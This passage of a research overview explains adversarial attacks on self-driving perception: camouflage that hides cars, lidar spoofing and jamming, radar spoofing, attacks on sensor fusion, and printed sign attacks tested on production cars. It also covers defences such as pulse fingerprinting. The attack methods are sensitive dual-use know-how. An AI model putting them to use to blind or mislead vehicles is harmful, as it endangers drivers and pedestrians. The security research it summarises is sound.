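*DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack on stereo cameras that uses two light sources, one of which looks brighter to the left lens and the other to the right. The stereo-matching software treats the two lights as a single object and reports an obstacle close to the camera.

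Systems that estimate distance from a single camera rely on what they have learned about how objects look at different distances. They don't match two images, so neither attack works on them, but an attacker can exploit what they have learned. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) reports errors of more than 10 metres from printed textures on model vehicles.

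Repeating patterns can also cause errors by accident. The University of Florida notes that ordinary fences can have the same effect as an attacker's stripes. Manufacturers therefore have a safety reason to fix the problem even if they don't expect an attack.

### Other vehicles

Many recent camera systems merge the images from all around the car into one overhead map, called a bird's-eye view, and detect vehicles in that map. A pattern that hides a car from one camera may not hide it in the merged map. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a whole-car camouflage designed to hide the car in the merged map.

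Researchers rendered each scene in a simulator with and without the camouflaged car. They then adjusted the camouflage to make the network's overhead maps of the two versions as similar as possible. These maps contain numbers the network computes from the images, so the camouflage doesn't have to look like empty road to a person.

The comparison worked only when they limited it to the part of the map around the car, about 3% of the whole. They measured detection with average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning better detection. The network they used to design the camouflage scored 0.618 on normal paint, 0.612 on camouflage designed by comparing the whole map, and 0.191 on camouflage designed by comparing only the part around the car.

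For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues covered a full-size Audi with the printed design and recorded it with a six-camera rig. They measured the share of detections of the normally painted car that disappeared when the camouflage was added. It was 49.6% for the network they had used in the design and averaged 51.18% across three networks they hadn't used. An older camouflage, designed for detectors that process one image at a time, averaged about 36% on the same three. The new design is clearly better, but a good part of its effect doesn't depend on attacking the merged map.

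Once a car has been detected, tracking can make up for scattered misses, as it can with a stop sign. But these misses probably cluster, because the camouflage works much better from some viewpoints than others. In simulation, the car's detection score was 0.005 at one combination of direction and distance and 0.641 at another. A vehicle that stayed at a viewpoint where the camouflage works well could therefore miss the car for much longer than one would expect from the average.

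Lyu and colleagues tested the networks on recorded images, without tracking, planning or braking, so the effect on a moving vehicle is unknown. The design fits only one car's shape, so another type of car would need a new design.

Attackers can also make camera-based detectors report objects that don't exist. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes posters that do this while blending into the road surface.

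### How the attacks compare

The table roughly compares the main attacks. The cost column is a judgement based on what each attack involves, since most of the studies don't report costs.

| Attack | Cost and effort | What people would see | How long it stays | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign | Low once designed | Something like graffiti | Until someone removes it | The target network, or a similar one |
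| Dirty road patch | Moderate, with work in the roadway | A stained repair | Until someone removes it | The lane-centring software and the exact road |
| Poster under a traffic light | Low once designed | An odd poster | Until someone removes it | The target network |
| Laser into the camera | High, with precise aim and timing | Little, as the beam is narrow | While the attacker aims it | The type of camera and its timing |
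| Projected phantom | Moderate | A picture, perhaps for a fraction of a second | While the projector is on | How long the system takes to react |
| Repeating pattern | Low if printed, moderate if projected | Stripes or checks | Depends on whether it is printed or projected | That the car uses stereo vision, and probably the camera's geometry |
| Car camouflage | High, with a full wrap for one type of car | A very unusual paint job | As long as the wrap stays on | A similar network and the car's shape |

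Printing is cheap, and computing power isn't much of a barrier either. Lyu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a single graphics processor to design their camouflage. Getting the attack into position is often harder. Someone laying a road patch has to work in a traffic lane, and someone using a laser has to hit the lens of a moving car.

Printed attacks pose the greater threat to a fleet because they stay in place, but they leave evidence that an operator can find and remove. Laser and projector attacks usually reach few cars at a time and need equipment near the road, but the attacker can work from a distance and leave nothing at the scene, as Kaspersky points out for phantoms.

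Some newer designs weaken this trade-off. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches on signs that work only under a car's headlights at night and are hard to notice by day. They also describe flickering lights that exploit a camera's rolling shutter, so that stripes appear across a sign in the image while people see nothing unusual. Both could stay in place for a long time without attracting complaints.

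Sato and colleagues note that an attacker can get the inside knowledge some attacks require by buying or renting the same model of car and reverse-engineering it, as Keen Security Lab had already done with Autopilot. Reverse-engineering takes considerable skill, and a software update might undo the work. Phantoms and repeating patterns don't require inside knowledge, so a manufacturer can't defend against them by keeping its neural networks secret.

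## Do lidar, radar and sensor fusion solve the problem?

Lidar and radar protect a car against many camera attacks. A printed pattern changes the colours a camera records but barely affects a lidar echo, so lidar can still detect a camouflaged car. It also gets no echo from a projected pedestrian, which has no body to reflect laser pulses. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, lets the car use this evidence. But attackers can deceive lidar and radar too, and the car still depends on its cameras to read signs and see the colour of traffic lights.

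### When the sensors disagree

Khan and colleagues describe two main ways of combining sensors. Early fusion combines the raw data, or features computed from them. The software uses the sensors' known positions to line up lidar points with camera pixels, and one network then detects objects in the combined data. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then matches the detections.

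Suppose someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. The camera image shows a person where the lidar points show flat ground. An early-fusion network has no explicit rule for this conflict, so the single score it produces depends on how it learned to weigh the two kinds of data. Real pedestrians in its training data almost always had lidar points on them, so the score will probably be lower than for a real person, but only testing can show how much lower.

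A late-fusion system gets a pedestrian from the camera detector and nothing from the lidar detector. To match detections, it projects each lidar box onto the image and measures the overlap:

overlap = area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover

If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object. The projected pedestrian has no lidar box to match, so the designers' rule for unmatched detections determines whether the car brakes. That rule also determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool:

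| Rule for accepting an object | To hide a real object | To create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors must detect it | One | Both |
| Either of two sensors is enough | Both | One |
| Two of three sensors must detect it | Two | Two |

With two sensors, one kind of attack is always as easy as it is with a single sensor. A third sensor removes that weakness, which is a good security reason to include radar. Real systems usually weigh confidence scores instead of counting votes, but the trade-off is similar.

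### Adding and removing lidar points

Lidar finds the distance to an object by timing an echo. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) gives the formula:

d = c × t / 2

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between the pulse and its echo. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 67 nanoseconds instead, the lidar records a point at 10 metres. A basic lidar can't distinguish the attacker's pulse from a real echo, because both are flashes of light at the right wavelength.

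To add a false car, the attacker has to place many points accurately, which requires predicting when the lidar will fire. Removing a real car is easier. The attacker floods the lidar with rapid pulses that drown out the real echoes, and the car's points scatter to random distances or disappear.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied both attacks on nine lidar models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). Earlier researchers trying to create false objects used about 200 points at most, while a convincing car just ahead needs around 2,000, so they had to find patterns that exploited weaknesses in the detector. Sato and colleagues added more than 6,000 points, enough to draw the whole car. But they could control the shape on only one model, the older VLP-16, which nearly all previous studies had used.

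Newer lidars resist this attack because of features that manufacturers added to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another. One such feature, timing randomisation, varies when each pulse leaves. An attacker who can't predict the timing can't control how far away each false point appears, so the points of a false car scatter along the line of sight. On the five lidars that Sato and colleagues measured, the typical error in distance ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres.

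They tested the effect on five detector designs trained on the same dataset. The detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases without randomisation, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. The protection depended heavily on the training data. Even with randomisation, one design reported the false car in every case when trained on the nuScenes dataset, but in only 16% when trained on Waymo's. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so it also detected a badly smeared one. The same sensitivity made it harder to hide a real car from it.

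The other feature, pulse fingerprinting, sends out pulses in a recognisable pattern, such as a pair with a particular gap, and rejects echoes that don't match. It reduced the success of appearing attacks by only 3% on average, because about 100 false points still got through by chance, enough to fool most detectors. It was much better against hiding attacks, because losing 100 points leaves most of a real car visible.

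Sato and colleagues then simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a parked sedan, using Baidu's Apollo driving software. When the hiding attack began 18 metres or more from the sedan, the car crashed in all ten runs with each of three lidars that lacked fingerprinting. It never crashed with the fingerprinting lidar. One of the three lidars without fingerprinting had timing randomisation, which Sato and colleagues rate as highly effective against hiding attacks. Randomisation lowered the attack's success rate at the detector level but didn't prevent the crashes.

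### A moving target and a stronger attack

Fingerprinting has since become less reliable. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiding attack that uses partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing to send far more pulses when they matter. Against three commercial lidars, it removed over 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide. At 20 metres, that area is about 7 metres across, or roughly two lanes.

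They also built a roadside system that could track a vehicle driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Their older flooding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they took as its braking distance. The new attack succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away. These results answer the objection that nobody could keep a laser on a moving lidar.

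The evidence that the attack can cause a crash comes from a different test, in which a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, hit a mock car that the attack had hidden. Sato and colleagues ran that test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road, and with an older lidar that lacked fingerprinting. Together, the tests make a crash at normal speed plausible but don't demonstrate one.

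Later papers support the distinction between adding and removing points. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes timing randomisation as an effective defence against added points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that no built-in feature is enough to stop a car from missing pedestrians.

Splitting each measurement into more pulses can give a lidar a better fingerprint, but it shortens the lidar's range. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so each pulse has to be weaker. With N pulses, the range falls to roughly 1/√N of what it was, so four pulses would cut a 200-metre range to about 100 metres. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* presents a chip that changes its fingerprint at random for every shot, so knowing the design doesn't help an attacker predict it.

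More accurate detectors aren't necessarily more secure. The University of Wuppertal's *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026) describes a comparison of four lidar detectors in which better benchmark scores didn't mean better resistance to attack.

### Other ways to deceive lidar

An attacker can also mislead a car about its own position through its lidar. Many automated vehicles locate themselves by comparing lidar points with earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of 4.2 metres or more, wider than a typical lane, in real-world tests with three common localisation methods.

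Lasers aren't the only option either. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes the use of electromagnetic interference to disturb a lidar's internal circuits.

An attacker can also fool lidar with mirrors, which need no electronics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested this on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, according to their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). A mirror can redirect laser pulses to another object and back, so that the lidar records an obstacle in empty space. It can also deflect pulses away, which hides whatever is there. In the tests, small mirrors costing under $60 produced false vehicles and triggered emergency braking.

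Timing randomisation and fingerprinting probably don't help against mirrors, since the echoes come from the lidar's own laser. A camera may not expose the trick either, because the reflection appears in its image too.

### Deceiving radar

Most car radars send out a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the distance:

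frequency gap = rate of rise × 2d / c

Suppose a radar's frequency rises by 20 MHz every microsecond. An echo from an object 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds, when the radar's frequency is 4 MHz above the echo's. The radar calculates distance from this gap, so an attacker who sends back an imitation chirp with a gap of 2 MHz makes an object appear at 15 metres. Radar measures speed from small changes between successive chirps, so an attacker can falsify that as well.

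Khan and colleagues report that such signals have created phantom obstacles, hidden real vehicles and changed a vehicle's apparent speed. Attackers can use reflective objects, such as ones wrapped in metal foil, instead of a transmitter.

Only 7 of the 48 studies in the review concern radar alone, compared with 17 each for cameras and lidar. Because radar has been studied less, the shortage of published attacks on it is weak evidence that it is secure, even though arguments for adding a third sensor often rely on that shortage.

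### Attacks on the combined picture

Fusion handles independent faults very well. If two sensors each miss one object in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same object about once in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can make both sensors fail at once. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) similarly argues that fusion improves robustness in ordinary conditions but struggles against coordinated attacks.

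Sensor fusion does stop crude attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), by Hallyburton and colleagues, found that a fused system could filter out false lidar points placed without regard to the camera image. The paper also introduced the frustum attack, which gets around this check.

A camera shows the direction of an object much more precisely than its distance. The places where an object could be and still appear inside a given box in the image form a pyramid with its tip at the camera, or a frustum if the tip is cut off. If an attacker puts false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, in front of the car or behind it, the points can match the camera image and still give the wrong distance.

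Suppose a real car is 20 metres ahead and the attacker adds a false one directly behind it at 25 metres. The false car's box is 20/25, or 0.8, times as wide and as high. If it lies entirely inside the real car's box, the overlap is:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

A late-fusion system with an overlap threshold of 0.5 would accept the match. It could then place the car 5 metres too far away and brake too late. It would reject a false car at 30 metres, where the overlap is only 0.44, so the check limits the attacker, but not by much.

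Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a lidar spoofing attack worked against six perception designs, three of which use fusion, and evaded three defences built to detect such spoofing. The attacker doesn't need to know the perception model. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, as saying that "just a few datapoints" can be enough.

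However, the attack requires precise control over where the false points appear. Sato and colleagues include it among the attacks that timing randomisation defeats, and they list its longest physical test as 5 metres from a stationary lidar. The attack therefore exposes a serious flaw in the logic of fusion but is probably a smaller threat to vehicles with recent lidars.

An attacker can avoid using lasers by making an object whose shape deceives both the camera and lidar, as Cao and colleagues did in 2021. Changing an object's surface changes both where lidar points land and how light and shadow fall in the camera image, so a computer can search for a shape that makes both detectors fail. The attacker has to know the models in detail, but doesn't have to aim or synchronise anything once the object is on the road. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to objects that interfere with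 cameras, lidar and radar together.

Sometimes an attacker needs to deceive only one sensor. In another 2024 study in the review, Cheng and colleagues attacked fused detectors through the camera alone. This is possible when a network has learned to rely heavily on camera features, even if the lidar data are correct.

### What researchers have left untested

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, of which only seven attack fused systems, and three of those interfere with just one sensor. The review sorts the attacks into 20 methods, but only 15 of the studies include real-world tests. Sixteen propose multi-sensor defences, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack they demonstrated.

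Khan and colleagues also conclude that lidar and radar attacks usually require white-box knowledge, unlike many camera attacks. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can flood a lidar with pulses without knowing its scanning pattern.

They propose their own combined attack, in which an infrared projection adds a pedestrian to the camera image and false lidar points add one at the same place on the road. They tested it by editing recorded data, without using a projector or laser. The detector reported the false pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene.

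This is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the review they say it processes lidar points. The false points alone may have fooled it.

The attacker needs equipment for both sensors, a clear view of the car and a rough idea of how its camera and lidar are positioned. The two false signals also have to occur within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car at 60 km/h moves 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a longer delay would put the two false pedestrians in noticeably different places.

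### Film over the sensors

Anyone who can touch the car can interfere with its sensors. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered lidars and cameras with a light-bending film that shifts the sensor's whole view to one side. USENIX lists their paper as the best at VehicleSec '26, a vehicle security conference.

Researchers tested the film in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. A 20-degree shift disrupted lane detection and lidar-based position tracking, which could send a car into the opposite lane. An object 20 metres away would appear about 7 metres from its true position. The detectors still recognised objects with nearly normal confidence, so their confidence scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

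Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that putting a patch over a sensor requires physical contact, but the sensors are on the outside of the car. Unlike an altered sign, a patch affects only the car it is on. A car with several sensors might also detect that the covered sensor's readings don't match the others.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis also use lidar and radar. People usually compare the two approaches on cost and ordinary safety, but the choice of sensors also affects security. The comparison below is a judgement based on how the attacks work, because manufacturers rarely give researchers access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles.

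| Attack | Cameras only | Cameras, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian | No independent check | Lidar and radar find no body |
| Camouflaged car | May miss it | Lidar and radar should still detect it |
| False laser or radio signals | Not affected | Possible, and hardest to stop when they hide objects |
| Object shaped to fool several sensors | Needs to fool only the cameras | Possible, but needs a more complex design |
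| Altered sign or traffic light | Exposed | Exposed, unless a map or another camera corrects the error |

Camera-only cars do have the advantage of offering fewer kinds of sensor to attack. Lidar spoofing, for example, does not affect them. A multi-sensor car may even be easier to stop with a false signal than a camera-only car if it brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle.

Extra sensors help most against attacks that hide obstacles, and driving into something is usually more dangerous than braking for no reason. A camera-only car also has to estimate distance from images. *π-Jack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues) attacks single-camera distance estimates by manipulating the perspective cues they depend on. Overlapping cameras offer some protection, but a visible pattern can fool several cameras at once, while lidar measures distance without using images. Multi-sensor cars therefore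 seem harder to attack overall, provided the fusion software doesn't let false data from one sensor override data from the others.

### Signs and traffic lights

Fusion helps least when the important information is colour or text. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole and, because it records the strength of each echo, can often pick out bright lane paint. But neither lidar nor radar can reliably distinguish a 30 mph limit from an 80 mph one on the same kind of plate, and neither can tell whether a traffic light is red or green.

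A stored map can make up for a missed stop sign, but it can't show the current colour of a traffic light, and it may not include a temporary speed limit or a stop sign put up that morning for roadworks. An attacker trying to deceive a multi-sensor car would therefore probably target a sign or a traffic light rather than attack the lidar with a laser, because fooling the cameras would be enough.

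## Do these attacks work on the cars people buy?

Most published attacks that hide road signs fail on production cars. In the broadest test so far, researchers tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the same popular car model, worked every time. Attacks that make a car detect a false sign have succeeded much more often, with a 97% success rate on two production cars in a 2025 test.

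### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested printed sign attacks on four production car models and presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Only two earlier studies of these attacks had included a production car, and each covered a single model. All four of the cars Wang and colleagues tested were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 and list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which is a decoy, so readers can't tell which car produced which result.

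C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Against each pair, Wang and colleagues used three published hiding attacks: RP2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack by Jia and colleagues. These were transfer attacks, designed on two surrogates (public detectors that stood in for the cars' own), YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN:

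5 pairs × 3 attacks × 2 surrogates = 30 combinations

They had to rebuild the attacks because the original researchers hadn't released their code. On the original test models, the rebuilt RP2 and Jia attacks performed within about three percentage points of the published results, and the rebuilt Zhao attack did considerably better. The failures are therefore unlikely to be due to poor copies.

The researchers tested the cars on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph and watched the dashboard. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it, or the 25 mph limit while passing that sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

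| Attack | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Success on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | Hid the stop sign from C2 in 3 of 3 runs when designed on Faster R-CNN, and failed otherwise |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | Hid the stop sign from C2 in 3 of 3 runs when designed on YOLO v5, and failed otherwise |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | Failed in every run |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

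The published success rates didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate failed on every car tested, although Jia and colleagues had fooled a production car with it, while the attack with the lowest rate was one of the two that succeeded. Success also depended on the surrogate model the researchers used to design the attack. RP2 hid the stop sign from C2 when they designed it on Faster R-CNN but failed when they designed it on YOLO v5, and the Zhao attack did the reverse.

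### What the 6.67% means for an attacker

The overall rate of 6.67% applies to an attacker who picks a pattern at random and uses it on whichever car comes along. An attacker who can rent the target model and try several patterns needs only one that works. Two of the six stop-sign patterns worked on C2, so such an attacker would soon have found one. If a pair of car and sign counts as defeated when at least one pattern works, the researchers defeated one of the five pairs, or 20%, using patterns that were not designed for that car. Other C2 cars with the same software probably share the weakness.

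Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. But every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, and if luck had played a large part, some would have had mixed results. The outcome seems to have depended on the pattern and the car, at least in that light and at that speed. More runs would have been difficult because testing one car already took over two hours and the light changes during an afternoon.

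Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five brands they list, although they tested only one model from each of four brands and the fifth was a decoy.

C2's failure is also less dramatic than a car running a stop sign, because the researchers recorded only a missing symbol on the display of a car with driver assistance. It would matter more if the driver relied on the display or if the car braked for stop signs by itself.

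### Cars that remember signs

The attacks did much worse on cars than on laboratory models, and Wang and colleagues pointed to a design they call spatial memorization as a reason. In this design, the system stores a detected sign's location as well as its type.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a parked car. They held up a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds of losing it. C1 had no such memory and no longer treated the sign as present after 20 seconds, the shortest wait they tried.

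Memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a car has m chances to detect a sign on its way past, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability x. If the chances are independent, the probability of success for the whole approach is:

- hiding attack: x^m
- appearing attack: 1 − (1 − x)^m

A hiding attack must succeed in every frame, so its single-frame success probabilities multiply, while an appearing attack needs to succeed in only one. With a single-frame success rate of x = 0.8 and m = 3 frames, hiding succeeds in 0.8³ = 51.2% of approaches and appearing in 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the figures are 3.1% and 96.9%. Tests on single frames alone would show the same success rate for both attacks.

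In practice, an attack's success rate varies with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each, written f₁ to fₙ. Their general formulas are:

- hiding attack: f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k
- appearing attack: 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − fₙ)^k
- where k = d / (n × v × t)

Here d is the distance from which the system can detect an unaltered sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the system needs to memorize a sign. The car therefore has d / (v × t) chances to memorize the sign during the approach, and k is the number of those chances in each stretch.

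An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50%. It always fails as a hiding attack, because the car memorizes the real sign in the first half, but always succeeds as an appearing attack, because the car memorizes the false sign in the second.

### Recalculating the published attacks

Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to white-box versions of the three attacks, which they measured outdoors from 30 metres down to the sign:

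| Attack | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 shows why the drop can be so large. It hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that missed the sign for most of the approach would almost certainly detect it near the end.

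The percentages are rough because nobody outside the manufacturers knows t, the time a car needs to memorize a sign. The parked-car experiment showed only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. At 30 mph, their formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

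The formulas also assume that an attack's chance of working at one moment doesn't depend on whether it worked the moment before. If an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next, hiding an object is easier than the formulas imply, and making one appear is harder. In the extreme case, a pattern works for the whole approach or not at all, so both attacks succeed with probability x and memory makes no difference. The all-or-nothing results on the cars look closer to that extreme than to independent chances.

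The recalculation may understate the danger for a car that brakes for stop signs by itself. Against its white-box target, the Zhao attack hid the sign in at least 99% of frames at every distance beyond 15 metres, and hid it less often at closer range. The car in the 2023 simulations needed roughly 15 metres to brake from 30 mph. A car that first detects the sign at 8 metres will display it but still overshoot the line, yet this counts as a failed attack under the formula.

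### How much does memory explain?

Some evidence supports memory as the reason the attacks did poorly on cars. When Wang and colleagues tried the three attacks on six unfamiliar laboratory detectors, the average success rate was 39.1% over single frames. After allowing for memory, it was 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% they found on the cars.

The explanation fits the individual cars less well. C1 has no spatial memory, so it should have been the easiest to fool, but none of the six stop-sign patterns worked on it. Two of them worked on C2, which does have spatial memory. Differences between the cars' neural networks probably mattered at least as much as memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor, and they don't know why C2 is vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned its detector to avoid false alarms, or may be using an older network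 design because new ones take a long time to reach production cars.

The low test speed may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary street, although blur at higher speeds could reduce the pattern's effect. By the paper's formula, a slower car has more chances to memorize a sign, and a hiding attack must succeed at every one. A 30-metre approach takes 13.4 seconds at 5 mph and 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If memorizing takes one second and the attack succeeds at each chance with probability 0.8, it would succeed in 5% of approaches at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph. This makes the result on C2 more worrying, because two patterns kept the sign hidden throughout a very slow approach.

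Map data can't explain the failures, because the signs stood on a rooftop for a few hours and no map would have included them. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that any of the brands they tested combine camera and map data to recognise signs.

They also didn't try to make the cars mistake one sign for another. How memory affects that kind of attack depends on which reading of a sign the car is designed to keep. If a later reading of a speed limit replaces an earlier one, the attack has to work only just before the car reaches the sign, but if the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away.

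### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their prediction that appearing attacks would do better came from the formulas. They compared a hiding attack and an appearing attack that Zhao and colleagues had published together. The hiding attack looked stronger over single frames, but after they accounted for memory, the appearing attack had a success rate of 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors, compared with 12.4% for the hiding attack.

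Memory also makes a sophisticated design less useful, because even a fairly crude false sign would usually work. One refinement by Zhao and colleagues raised an appearing attack's success rate in a single frame from under 70% to over 80%. With memory, the same refinement raised the success rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

A later test on production cars fits the prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an AI image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector classifies as road signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such a picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an unaltered one.

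The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times in each scenario. They designed one picture to produce a 5 km/h speed limit and another a "Children Crossing" warning. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so one success couldn't carry over into the next run. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes.

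The gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't only reflect the difference between appearing and hiding, because Ma and colleagues used a newer kind of attack that transfers much better even in single frames. In digital tests on eight detectors, it succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for the older appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues. Some of the improvement on the cars therefore comes from the better pattern rather than from memory.

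Like Wang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues recorded what the car displayed, and neither study included a robotaxi. A false limit of 5 km/h would be a nuisance if the car only showed it to the driver, but it could cause sudden braking on a fast road if the car adjusted its speed to match.

### A real camera is not a whole car

Some studies use equipment from production cars without testing the car's own software. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether flashing emergency lights could stop a detector from recognising the vehicle carrying them. They recorded footage with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and with six other commercial driver-assistance systems, then ran it through four publicly available detectors.

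On the Tesla footage, one detector's confidence score for the car fell from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 with them on. This shows that the problem also occurs with a production camera's lens and image processing. It doesn't show that the Tesla itself would have missed the car, and Feldman and colleagues say they had no access to Tesla's detectors. The tests on C1 to C4 are better evidence about production cars because the whole recognition system was running, though they don't show how the system works internally.

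### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

To find out whether a false or missing detection leads to an accident, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the car's decisions change what its sensors record next. *AD²* (2026), for example, counts the car's collisions and the red lights and stop signs it runs, and measures the share of its driving outside its lane. Most such tests take place in simulators. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which examines whether an attacker can divert a vehicle onto a different route, includes a physical test, but with a small model car.

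Ma and colleagues tested their false stop signs in a simulator, running each attack ten times. The car stopped unnecessarily in every run with the new pictures and in none with the older appearing attacks. They attribute the difference mainly to range. A detector recognised one of the older patterns only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the car's decision. So although an appearing attack needs to succeed only once, it must do so early enough if the goal is to make the car brake.

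In their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. It caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and in about 82% after they redesigned it around the car's braking distance. At 35 mph, one of the older stop-sign attacks never worked on a car that could brake hard. But when they limited the car to gentler braking, the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one common set of tracking settings and 50% with another.

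In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after an attack has fooled the network. They used OpenPilot, which more than 10,000 people have installed in their own cars. They inserted errors into its estimates of the distance to the car ahead or the curve of the lane, rather than showing it adversarial patches. The errors were the size of those that earlier patch attacks had caused. Without a driver or any safeguards, all 360 simulated drives ended in an accident.

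Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it relied on the same false data as the rest of the system. Two cars with equally vulnerable cameras could therefore carry very different risks, depending on where their emergency brakes get data.

False lane curves were harder to correct. A simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 48% of the accidents, and one who reacted in a second prevented 77.5%. When the attack falsified both distance and curve, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and a check on unsafe commands cut this to about 50%, mainly because the automatic braking overrode the driver. These figures assume that the attack has already worked, so they don't measure how often a real patch would cause a crash. The simulated driver also followed fixed rules, which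 made it more predictable than a real person.

Tests on full-size cars have since given some evidence of the link between detection errors and driving, though not from attacks. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of disturbance, such as rain, blur and missing lidar points, to recorded data. They then added those that ran fast enough for live use to a research car's sensor data as it drove along a city street at 20 km/h. The car used either a camera-based neural network that steered directly or a lidar-based system with separate perception and planning.

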